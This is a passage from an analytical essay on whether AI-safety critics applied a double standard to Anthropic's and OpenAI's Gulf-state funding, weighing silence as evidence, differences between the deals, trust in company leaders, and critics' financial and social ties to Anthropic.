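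Critics who said nothing about MGX's stake in OpenAI and then nothing about its stake in Anthropic were at least consistent. One could argue that they should have been stricter with Anthropic, given what its chief executive had written about authoritarian governments, but that would be a complaint about their priorities and wouldn't show that they favored Anthropic.

### How much a missing post proves

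If a critic's archive for July and August 2025 contains nothing about the Gulf memo, that is weak evidence that the critic excused Anthropic.

A weekly writer usually covers a story once. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* appeared within a day or so of the memo, so any comment would most likely have been in that week's issue. Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, from the week of the leak, led with the plan but also advertised an item on Anthropic's lobbying. Its *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*, published a week later, advertised one on OpenAI's fundraising. These headlines are weak evidence of bias because a short list of topics reveals very little about how the newsletter judged either company.

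Safety critics also had other news to follow in August. OpenAI was about to release GPT-5, and critics were arguing about whether Amodei had dismissed their whole case as "gobbledegook" in his interview with Big Technology. Some demanded that he clarify the remark and urged Anthropic's employees to press him on it, which they would have been unlikely to do if they wanted to protect the company.

Some public comments have also been taken down, including one in which Moskovitz described his understanding of Anthropic's policy on advancing the frontier. It survives because people who saw it quoted it.

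Former employees are the people most likely to know whether an investor pressured a company, but some were not free to speak. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had asked some departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company and not to reveal that they had signed. The OpenAI agreements became public in May 2024. That July, Anthropic said it was removing such terms and would not enforce the old ones against people raising safety concerns. Until then, former employees' silence was almost no evidence about either company.

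Even a complete archive would not settle whether critics held both companies to one standard. An unbiased critic who comments on one large funding deal in five would have a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of saying nothing about either of Anthropic's 2026 rounds with MGX. Silence would be evidence of bias only if, over many deals, the same critic regularly wrote about OpenAI's and skipped Anthropic's.

### Why OpenAI drew harsher words

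Critics used harsher language about OpenAI's funding than about Anthropic's, and this difference still needs explaining. There are four plausible reasons, and each would lead us to expect different things.

| Reason | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The deals differed | Harsher words for OpenAI only where its deal was worse |
| Critics trusted Anthropic's staff | Assurances accepted from Anthropic that critics would reject from OpenAI |
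| Critics had ties to Anthropic | Milder criticism from people with shares, or with friends who have shares |
| Critics were busy with other issues | Little comment on similar deals at either company |

Differences between the deals explain the most visible part of the gap. "Theft" was about a nonprofit's claim on future profits, and Anthropic never had a nonprofit parent. The nearest equivalent at Anthropic is what its leaders told early backers. According to the governance essay, Moskovitz and a former FTX executive, both connected with early investments, left conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier. By its own account, Anthropic then pushed the frontier with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024.

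Some Anthropic employees have said that this was a rough strategy, never a commitment. If it was a commitment, Anthropic broke a promise to people who had funded it, much as critics say OpenAI did to its donors. But OpenAI's donors had given their money away, while Anthropic's early investors got shares that became extremely valuable. People who wanted a slower race and never owned any stock have the best claim to have lost out.

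Inattention explains the near-silence about MGX better than favoritism does, because the near-silence extended to both companies. But inattention doesn't explain why the two essays discussed Anthropic's Gulf money and not OpenAI's. The simplest explanation is that the essays were about whether to trust Anthropic, so they covered its investors.

Trust is harder to measure. The writer on the founders describes a community that at first broadly supported Anthropic and recommended it to engineers, but had begun to sour on it by 2025. Part of this trust rested on personal contact. Employees told outsiders that staff asked Amodei hard questions in meetings and on Slack and that he gave compelling answers. Hearing this from a friend is some evidence, but outsiders can't check it, and it may lead them to accept a promise such as "hold firm" more readily than they would from Altman. A commentator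 quoted in the governance essay draws the opposite lesson from the conversation with Moskovitz, arguing that if Amodei could leave a major investor with a false impression, even by accident, other people should be slower to feel reassured.

Trusting one company more than another isn't necessarily a double standard. If Anthropic's leaders have kept more of their promises, a critic should give their next promise more weight. But critics shouldn't rely on trust when they could check, for example by asking Anthropic to publish any requests it gets from state investors.

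### Critics with a stake in Anthropic

Some prominent people in the safety community had money in Anthropic from the start. Jaan Tallinn led its first large round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and major donor to AI safety work, invested in the same round. According to the founders essay, Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, advised Moskovitz to invest.

FTX invested about a year after Tallinn and Moskovitz, and the terms on which it later sold its shares imply that it had paid roughly $11 for each. By the close of Anthropic's first day of trading, each of those shares was worth about $972 after adjusting for the share split, or about 86 times the purchase price. Tallinn and Moskovitz presumably paid less than FTX, so any shares they kept would have gained even more.

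Many more people stand to benefit indirectly. Some of the stock the founders have pledged to give away may go to organizations that work on AI safety or employ people who write about it. Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum are already discussing which causes "the AI windfall" might support. A researcher whose next grant may come from Anthropic stock has a reason not to damage the company, even if nobody mentions it.

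Friendship can have a similar effect without any money. One LessWrong writer, quoted in the governance essay, described asking several Anthropic employees at a happy hour about Moskovitz's belief that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. They agreed that it was "kinda weird", and the conversation moved on. The writer later called this an extremely big deal and regretted letting it go. Most people would have done the same among friends, so this kind of influence rarely leaves a record.

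These ties may matter less than they appear to, because the same network was once close to OpenAI and many people in it later turned against the company. Karnofsky recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI while he was living with the Amodei siblings, before they left to found Anthropic. The grant helped make OpenAI respectable among safety researchers who had doubted it. The relationship may still have delayed criticism. The writer on the founders thinks this happens each time, with supporters believing a company's leaders for years and turning against them only once the evidence is hard to ignore.

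Owning shares doesn't always make people loyal, either. The governance essay reports that some people who heard the early assurances about the frontier now think Amodei broke his word. A funding round also strengthens the company but shrinks existing shareholders' stakes, so they have no simple reason to defend every new investor.

Ties to Anthropic are a plausible reason for some of the critics' silence about its investors, but nobody can say how much. Finding out would require comparing what critics with and without a stake wrote about the same deal, and critics do not routinely publish their holdings or expected grants. Safety critics could disclose their holdings, as financial journalists do when they write about a company whose shares they own, and could add whether their employer expects donations from Anthropic's staff or founders.
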